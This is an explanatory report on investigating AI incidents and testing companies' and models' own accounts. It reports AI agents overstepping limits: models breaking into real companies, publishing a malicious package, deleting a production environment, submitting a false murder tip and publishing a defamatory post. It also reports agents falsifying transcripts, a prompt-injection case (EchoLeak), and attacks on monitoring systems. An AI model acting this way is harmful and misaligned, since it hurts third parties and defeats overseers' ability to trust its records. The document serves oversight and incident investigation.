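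An answer is weaker evidence when whoever gives it stands to gain from it, though it may still be true. Suppose a company blames the user 90% of the time when the user was at fault and 60% of the time when its product was. The company is then only 1.5 times as likely to blame the user when the user was at fault as when the product was. An explanation that goes against a company's interests, like OpenAI's admission, deserves more weight.

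### Anthropic's test intrusions

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which resemble ExploitGym's tasks but take place on a fictional network. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

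In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

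In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. This explanation suited Anthropic because a network setting is much easier to fix than a model's judgement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion.

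The explanation also put some of the blame on a contractor, Irregular. Nolan attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* quotes an Irregular spokesperson who praised Anthropic's transparency but did not say who had made the mistake. A contractor has little to gain from disputing a client's account in public. The specification for the test environment and the companies' messages about network access would show who had agreed to keep the environment offline and who was supposed to check.

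Anthropic had inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning. A year earlier, its own researchers' hint experiments had shown that such reasoning often leaves out what influenced a model. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to the models' biased reasoning about the evidence and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

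The change of mind came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from saved points in the transcripts and altered what they saw. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way, so its stated doubts had little effect on what it did. Its behavior did change when the tool output stated flatly that the host was on the public internet. In those runs it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it.

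Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, so Anthropic tested whether permission mattered more.

| What the researchers added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

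These results partly support the configuration explanation, because none of the original prompts had specified which systems were in scope. But the information available to the model also gave reason to doubt that it had permission. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised. When it was then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether this covered a real company's live system, it always acknowledged that the authorisation did not.

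Anthropic was cautiously optimistic in July partly because the research model, the newest of the three, had decided to stop. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the single run had made the model look much more careful than it was.

Both explanations are needed. Anthropic is probably right that none of these intrusions would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But the open connection explains only how the models reached real companies, not why Opus 4.7 went on to download the records of people it had recognised as real users. We would expect a human tester in that position to stop and ask. A mistakenly open connection also can't explain what Mythos 5 did in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*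 (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations.

The configuration deserves more of the blame in a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was found by Anthropic only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's own harness, not in Irregular's environment. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine.

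Anthropic also traced part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a product decision. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but now calls removing the exercises a mistake. No transcript of the incident could have revealed this decision, and the model had no record of it.

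The September account deserves more weight than the July one because it was worse for Anthropic and relied on more than what the models said. But it still came from the company under investigation. Anthropic also presents itself as safety-minded and uses the incidents to argue for pacing AI development, so it benefits somewhat from being candid. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement had an effect even before the investigation began. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, and its July search had missed those transcripts.

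### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The model had seen nobody and was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

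Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission. It explained that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. This explanation attributes the incident to configuration, and it is incomplete because a model that treats an invented sighting in a murder case as harmless has poor judgement about what is destructive, whatever its instructions say about forms. Anthropic could measure how much the instructions and the model's judgement each contributed by rerunning the test on copies of the page, with and without a ban on submitting forms, and counting the invented sightings.

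The police also had an interest in their own account. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and credited their safeguards with limiting the impact, since the website had flagged the tip as spam. They did not explain why it was flagged. If the filter caught it for an unrelated reason, such as the time or the sender's address, the next false tip might reach a detective. The filter's record of that submission would show why it was flagged.

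Anthropic took 72 days to discover that the tip had been submitted and nine more to report it. Better monitoring could therefore have removed most of the delay, while a faster reporting rule could have removed at most nine days.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that customers use to track their spending went down in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

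*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the same outage, in which Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. The two accounts may describe the same fact in different words. If the engineer's permissions allowed changes without a second signature, Kiro did not have to defeat any control to make them. Amazon's access logs and permission settings would show whether Kiro defeated a control, and Kiro's transcript would show whether a person had approved the deletion.

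Amazon's comparison with other tools is true but leaves out how often each would cause such an incident. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers asked to fix a bug would probably not choose to. Amazon could test whether Kiro is more likely to do so by giving it the same task and permissions many times in a copy of the system, then comparing the results with what its engineers usually do.

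Amazon developed and deployed the agent and employed its "user", so it was responsible under every explanation. Its choice of explanation mattered mainly for Kiro's reputation, because Amazon also sells the tool to other companies. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on an agent's configuration, not only on the model. That supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions, but it doesn't make the configuration the engineer's fault, because an employer decides which permissions an agent can inherit.

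### xAI's unauthorized modification

On May 14, 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok account's instructions on X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. xAI did not name the person.

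Grok had told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim of genocide as real. Unlike its later answers about its suspension, this statement was about text that could have been in its context. xAI confirmed in its announcement that there had been an instruction. Grok could not tell whether the person who wrote it had permission, so its reference to its "creators" was not evidence that the company's leaders had approved the change.

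Calling the change "unauthorized" moves the blame from the company to an individual, yet that individual could change a public chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night without a second person's approval. In February 2025 an xAI executive had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The earlier case makes a second unapproved change more believable, but it also means xAI had known about the weakness for three months.

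Critics pointed out that Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. This suggests a possible motive but is not evidence that he ordered the change. The version history of Grok's instructions would show who changed what and when, and xAI's internal messages might show whether anyone had asked for the change. xAI later published the instructions and promised a review process and round-the-clock monitoring. Outsiders can read the published wording, but they have to trust xAI that it is the version in use. The published instructions also don't identify who was behind the change in May.

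### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines. A post then appeared on the agent's blog accusing Shambaugh, by name, of prejudice and of protecting his own position. An apology followed on the same blog.

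At first nobody knew who ran the agent, so readers could not tell whether it had decided to write the attack or a person had told it to. An anonymous person later came forward as the operator, said the agent was a social experiment with little supervision, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. They also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, so the operator could not say exactly how some of the lines had got there.

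The operator had a reason to say that the agent acted alone, because a person who orders a defamatory article may have to pay damages. Shambaugh, the target of the post, had no similar reason to protect anyone, but he had only the public traces to go on. These showed the agent working day and night, which suggests automation, but they can't rule out that a person directed it, because a single message could have prompted the post.

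The best evidence would be the operator's messages to the agent, as stored by the chat service or the company that supplied the model, and earlier versions of the personality file. An investigator would need to know whether the operator asked for the post before it appeared or only complained about Shambaugh afterwards. The agent's apology adds very little evidence. Even if the operator's account is completely true, a person gave an agent combative instructions and the means to publish without review.

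### What companies have to report

In all five cases, the companies or people involved decided how much of their evidence to release. Reporting laws limit that choice, mainly by specifying what a company must disclose to an authority and how soon.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | At most 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Legislators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems |
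| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, and enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

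The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After reporting an incident, a provider must investigate, but may not first alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would stop a company from retraining a faulty model before the authority could test it. Coding agents are not usually high-risk systems, so the rule would not have protected the evidence in the Replit or Kiro cases.

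For general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Reports should also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. Of the rules in the table, this comes closest to requiring a company to explain an incident, although the company writes the analysis itself.

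SB 53 requires much less. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The company does not have to give a cause. Qualifying events are rare. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

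On the published facts, none of the five cases seems to meet California's definition. Anthropic's models broke into companies and invented a witness statement, but they injured nobody and did not cause damage on that scale. Such intrusions come closer to the European code's category of cybersecurity breaches, depending on their severity. The public knows about them mainly because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

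Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so a company that doesn't search its transcripts may never trigger them. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside systems since January, but Anthropic did not notice any of the intrusions until late July, so a legal duty to report within 72 hours would have made no difference in those months.

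None of these laws requires independent confirmation of a company's explanation before the company files a report. European authorities can demand documents, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine a provider for misleading information. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York is setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator. These powers should discourage outright lies, but a company can emphasise a true and convenient cause, as Anthropic did in July, without breaking any of these rules.

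Outside review is mostly voluntary, and the company sets many of the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of research, not these incidents. For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, so readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

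The US government has also responded to the October disclosures. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, and the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) describes a mandate to report security incidents. If that mandate covers minor incidents, it would apply to cases that California's law leaves out.

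Civil liability gives companies a different reason to release evidence. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, so withholding a transcript could cost more than releasing it. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not compensate a founder in Lemkin's position for a lost business database.

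### An AI system's account in court

If one of these disputes reached a US federal court, a lawyer might want to show the jury what the agent had said. The rules for witnesses assume that a witness is a person who has personal knowledge of the matter, swears or affirms to tell the truth, and normally faces cross-examination. The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside court because the other side can't question the speaker, but it defines a statement as something a person asserts.

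Courts have generally held that purely machine-generated output is not hearsay. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied this to a marker that Google Earth had automatically placed on a map from a set of coordinates. Because no person had made the assertion, the court treated possible error as a question of authentication. A party can authenticate such evidence by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process produces an accurate result.

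This works well for a server log, because the same event should produce the same entry and an engineer can explain how. A model's explanation of its motives resembles testimony, but it is given without personal knowledge or an oath, and it lacks the consistency of an instrument's output. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one of Anthropic's questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Opus 4.7 usually claimed that it had authorisation, but always conceded in answer to the next question that it had none. A lawyer for either side could keep asking until the model gave a useful answer, then print only that one.

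A New York judge faced a simpler version of this problem in 2024 in *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages but could not recall what he had asked it. The judge entered one investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. Copilot's replies also included a statement that experts should verify its output before anyone used it in court. The judge held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI and that a court should examine its reliability before admitting it.

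Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would create a similar test for federal courts. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court could admit this evidence only if it met the standard for experts, which means it would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

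The proposed Rule 707 would cover some self-reports more clearly than others. It would apply to an agent's technical diagnosis of why a database failed, and the party relying on that diagnosis would have to show that the model diagnoses such failures reliably. "I deleted the database without permission" is closer to what an ordinary eyewitness would say and doesn't clearly count as expert testimony, so the best-known kind of AI confession might avoid the new test. A judge could still exclude it under existing rules if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

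The value of an agent's statement as evidence also depends on what it is offered to prove. The Replit agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible could still be good evidence of what Lemkin had been told. Similarly, the Air Canada tribunal needed to know only that the chatbot had given the passenger the wrong information. Problems arise when a party uses an agent's statement to prove that the statement is true, especially if it is about a motive. An expert could instead testify about how the model behaved across many reruns and differently worded questions. The other side could then cross-examine the expert about the method, whereas it can't usefully cross-examine the model.

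## How to check an AI system's account

An expert who told a court how a model behaved in hundreds of reruns would first have to show that the transcript used for those reruns was genuine. Investigators outside court also need to know who could have changed a piece of evidence before they consider what it suggests.

### Who could have altered the evidence

| Evidence | Example | Who could have altered it | Best use |
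|---|---|---|---|
| Outside record | A cloud provider's audit log | The provider and its administrators | Establishing which commands ran, when, and with whose credentials |
| Record the agent can write to | Command history, commit messages, a log made by the agent's own script | The agent, and anyone else with access to the machine | The same, if something else confirms it |
| Reasoning written at the time | Chain of thought | The model that composed it, and whoever stores it | Learning what the model was considering |
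| Answer given afterwards | A debrief or an apology | The model, which by then has the outcome and the question in its context | Finding things to check |

To decide which row a file belongs in, an investigator should check its permissions rather than rely on its name. Harnesses usually write transcripts where agents cannot reach them, but OpenAI's agents falsified at least 96 of theirs during the Hugging Face incident. The investigator should also check who else had access. As far as anyone outside Amazon knows, Kiro could not reach the company's logs, but Amazon had a stake in what they showed.

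The order in the table works best for claims about actions. A provider's log of a deletion doesn't include the reason for it, so reasoning from the third row may be the best evidence of motive. It is better than a later answer because the model wrote it before anyone had complained. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that it is still a self-report. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's output and the resulting change, then marking every place where the words and actions differ.

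In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, the way web developers treat text from strangers. He also recommends treating the systems that record and display this output as security-critical infrastructure. The output might contain control characters that hide a line on a reviewer's screen, or instructions aimed at the AI model that summarises transcripts, so the software should neutralise both before anyone reads the file. Monitoring systems need the same attention. METR lists two exercises from 2026, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring of its agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

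### Chaining a log with hashes

An append-only log allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Someone with enough access could still replace the whole file, so engineers often add a chain of hashes to make a replacement detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

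| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, agent lists the tables | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:31, agent deletes the table "appointments" | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:03:05, agent reports "cleanup finished" | a94b | 3fd0 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "agent reads the table". Its hash becomes, say, 58c2, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, a94b, so the two no longer match. The forger can fix this by putting 58c2 into entry 3 and recalculating entry 3's hash. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who had kept a copy of entry 3's original hash, 3fd0, could detect the change.

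The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the forger doesn't control, such as a customer or an auditor. If it sends one every hour, a forger can still rewrite anything logged since the last hash was sent. The outside copy also protects against deletions from the end of the log. Without it, a forger could delete entry 3 and leave two entries that form a valid chain.

Even an intact chain with an outside copy proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the company sent that copy. If a faulty tool reported "0 rows deleted" when it had deleted thousands, the chain will preserve the false figure. The recorded times will also be wrong if the clock was wrong. The chain can't show actions that the software never logged, which of two people using the same password took an action, or why the agent deleted the table.

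### Which records to keep

Companies have to decide what to log before they know what will go wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups and use them to work out what to log. Their framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace the chain of causes from an organisation's practices to a pilot's mistake.

| Group of causes | What it covers | Records that help most |
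|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding | The standing instructions, logs from each part of the scaffolding, system documentation, a history of changes |
| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, the tools available, the information the agent received | User prompts, web pages and other inputs, tool versions, permissions, errors, the state of each tool before and after |
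| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The agent's reasoning, responses and actions |

The reasoning, responses, actions and timestamps help with all three groups. Reconstructing the incident also requires the exact model version, its settings and access to the model. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that show in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

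The Cincinnati installation involved factors from three groups. The agent's standing instructions conflicted about when to ask first, which is a system factor. The forwarded thread about the tool was a contextual factor, and reading "continué" as permission was an error of understanding. Each suggests a different repair, and the lab could have made any of these repairs without deciding which factor was the "real" cause.

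Ezell and colleagues' table of records does not link user prompts or outside information to cognitive errors. That seems too narrow, because an investigator has to know that a warning was there to tell whether an agent overlooked it.

EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which happened, but Copilot's reasoning and intermediate prompts might. The difference matters because a better filter for marking outside text would help mainly if Copilot hadn't distinguished the instructions from the user's requests.

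Keeping all this costs money and exposes private data, so companies delete it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it kept nothing. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip in Philadelphia. If a customer took that long to notice a similar incident, a developer with a 30-day rule would already have deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when someone reports a problem, and store logs longer for agents that handle purchases, financial decisions or other risky work. Companies would mostly have to do this voluntarily, because the legal duties to keep logs rarely cover coding agents.

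### Testing a stated cause

If an agent says it deleted a table because it mistook the live database for a test copy, investigators can change what the agent could see and check whether it still deletes the table. They restore the transcript to just before the damaging command and connect the model to a copy of the database, so that a second deletion harms nobody. They run the model many times with the transcript unchanged and many times with one detail changed, then compare how often it deletes the table in each version.

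Each version of the test needs to be run many times because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 6 of 10 runs of the original setup and in 2 of 10 runs with a clearer database label. Even if the label made no difference and the agent deleted the table 40% of the time in both versions, a gap at least that large would appear about 11% of the time. With 60 deletions in 100 runs against 20 in 100, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a million tries.

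The rates also limit what else could explain the original incident. Of the 60 deletions in the unchanged runs, about 20 might have happened with the clearer label too, so the unclear label was necessary for at least 40, or two-thirds. Revoking the agent's permission to delete tables might have prevented all 60, so the two-thirds figure isn't the label's share of the cause.

Any edit changes more than the factor the investigator wants to test. For example, a label reading "LIVE CUSTOMER DATA" in capital letters also suggests that someone is worried about the database. A third set of runs, with an equally noticeable but irrelevant edit, shows whether the agent becomes more careful whenever anything stands out.

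Rerunning the model also requires the version involved, which the developer may have restricted access to, as OpenAI did with its research model. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest checking whether a replay stays consistent with the same tools and random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). If it doesn't, the saved copy may be missing something that affected the original run.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests of Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations, both compared that model with newer ones and found it the most aggressive. They disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because the models noticed the evaluation.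 A rerun after an incident raises the same doubt. If the model suspects a test equally often in every version, the comparison may still be useful, even though all the rates are too low. If the edit makes the test more obvious, the comparison is misleading, so investigators should count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each version.

### Questioning the model

Questioning an AI system about an incident takes less work than rerunning the incident, and can suggest what to rerun. An investigator should first save the transcript and switch off the agent's tools, since an agent that can still run commands might alter the evidence while looking for an answer. The investigator should then ask each question in a fresh copy of the transcript, so that the model can't copy an earlier answer or adopt someone's correction.

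The first question should be open, such as "What happened to the appointments table?" Investigators can then take one claim at a time and ask for the transcript line that supports it. The questions also have to cover the state of the system. The Cincinnati debrief, for example, left out the folders on the disk. Asking the agent for a list of every file, account and setting it had changed, with the command for each, would have given the lab something to compare with an inventory.

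Asking a question repeatedly with different wording helps to measure how easily the answer changes. An investigator might ask a neutral version 20 times, then 20 versions that assume the agent is guilty and 20 that assume it is innocent. If the agent admits the deletion 19, 19 and 18 times, the wording had little effect. If it does so 10, 19 and 2 times, its answers mostly depend on the wording. Even if the 20 neutral answers agree, they count as only one piece of evidence.

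A control question about something that never happened is even more useful. Suppose the agent sent no emails, and the investigator asks 20 fresh copies of it why they emailed the customers. If six apologise or give a reason, the model accepts false accusations about 30% of the time. Even if it always admits what it did, it is then at most about 3.3 times as likely to admit to an act like that when it did it as when it didn't (a likelihood ratio of 3.3).

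### Using AI analysts

People can't read millions of transcripts, so AI models increasingly do much of it. The models used in the August investigation at OpenAI made errors that the team took some time to notice. People can estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample, provided it also includes transcripts that the AI marked as clean. If a person checks 60 findings and all are correct, the true error rate could still be close to 5%, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time would pass such a check about one time in 20.

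Random checks rarely uncover something that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, so investigators can plant known examples. They might add 20 doctored transcripts and count how many the analyst finds. If it finds 16 and never raises a false alarm, it misses 20% of cases like those, and when it doesn't flag a transcript, the odds that the transcript is free of the problem rise fivefold (1 / 0.2). The planted examples have to resemble the incidents investigators are looking for, since an analyst that detects crude forgeries may miss subtle ones.

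Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search somewhat like this, which the company ran after its July search missed the fourth incident. The July search had relied on an AI agent to choose which transcripts to scan. The later search was much larger, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

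Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but the test was small. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than an unknown kind of incident would be. Planting examples among the transcripts covered by the July search could not have exposed its mistake, because the transcripts of the fourth incident were not among them.

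A model from another developer can reread a sample of the transcripts, as long as it doesn't see the first model's conclusions. If each model misses 20% of the hidden problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. The second reading adds little if they tend to misread the same passages, so a person should read the transcripts where the two disagree and some where they agree.

It may also help to hide the agent's reasoning from one of the analysts. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* discusses a monitor in the Anthropic incidents that had accepted the model's reasoning. An analyst that sees only the commands can't adopt the agent's excuses, but it will also understand less of what happened. Chaduvula and colleagues took a related precaution by not telling their AI judge whether each run had succeeded, since a judge that knows the outcome can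 look for faults to match it.

AI systems have had difficulty finding the exact step where a job went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

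Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported step accuracy of 47.5% on the automatically built systems in the same collection and 29.3% on the harder, hand-built ones. Its method prompted the model to infer hidden causes, propose a correction and predict what would have followed, which roughly simulates a rerun. Both results predate the current models, so they are a poor guide to what an analyst can do now. An investigator can measure an analyst's current accuracy by planting known faults at known steps.

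Chaduvula and colleagues asked more broadly which kinds of fault accompany failure. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this fault were 49% less likely to succeed. An investigator can therefore look for this fault first, but the correlation doesn't show that it caused any particular failure, because a hard task could produce both the fault and the failure.

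### What outside investigators need

A user can check a restored database, but most of what is needed for a rerun or a review of training can come only from the developer. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

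METR wants to know which models were involved, in what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. Investigators should also establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The remaining questions are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

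METR asks that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers. For the most thorough work, it suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see what changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and to follow a narrower one that establishes the basic facts.

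At OpenAI in August, Wijk and colleagues got the interviews and many of the transcripts, but they could not run the research model or examine its training.

The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents, announced on September 9, has broader terms. Anthropic permitted its employees to share confidential information and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which can show whether the behaviour was an exception. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If it began on the day of the announcement, it would have ended in early November, but METR's list of publications up to November 5 has no report from the inquiry.

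In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced more permanent arrangements. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff, with other evaluators on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
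| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Developer's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Neither company can simply block a report it dislikes, which is an improvement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, makes the lack of a veto his main point. Under earlier terms, which included a veto, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's own risk report to work from.

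Anthropic's terms are better suited to an unexpected incident, because an investigator with an employee's access can follow unforeseen leads. An agreed scope, like the one for the August inquiry at OpenAI, can exclude awkward questions in advance. But OpenAI has four organisations that may be able to check one another's findings, while Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. How useful the terms are will depend on what the companies redact, and the assessors should at least say when a redaction affects a conclusion.

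Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is persuasive because the model responsible for most of that attack never reached the public. However, Apollo benefits from the conclusion because OpenAI later chose it as one of its assessors. Access also isn't enough. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

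### An invented deletion, claim by claim

Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics uses an AI agent to maintain its booking system, and one afternoon the appointments table disappears. A manager asks the agent what happened. It replies that it deleted the table while clearing out test data, that it thought it was connected to the test database, that the data cannot be recovered, and that it takes full responsibility.

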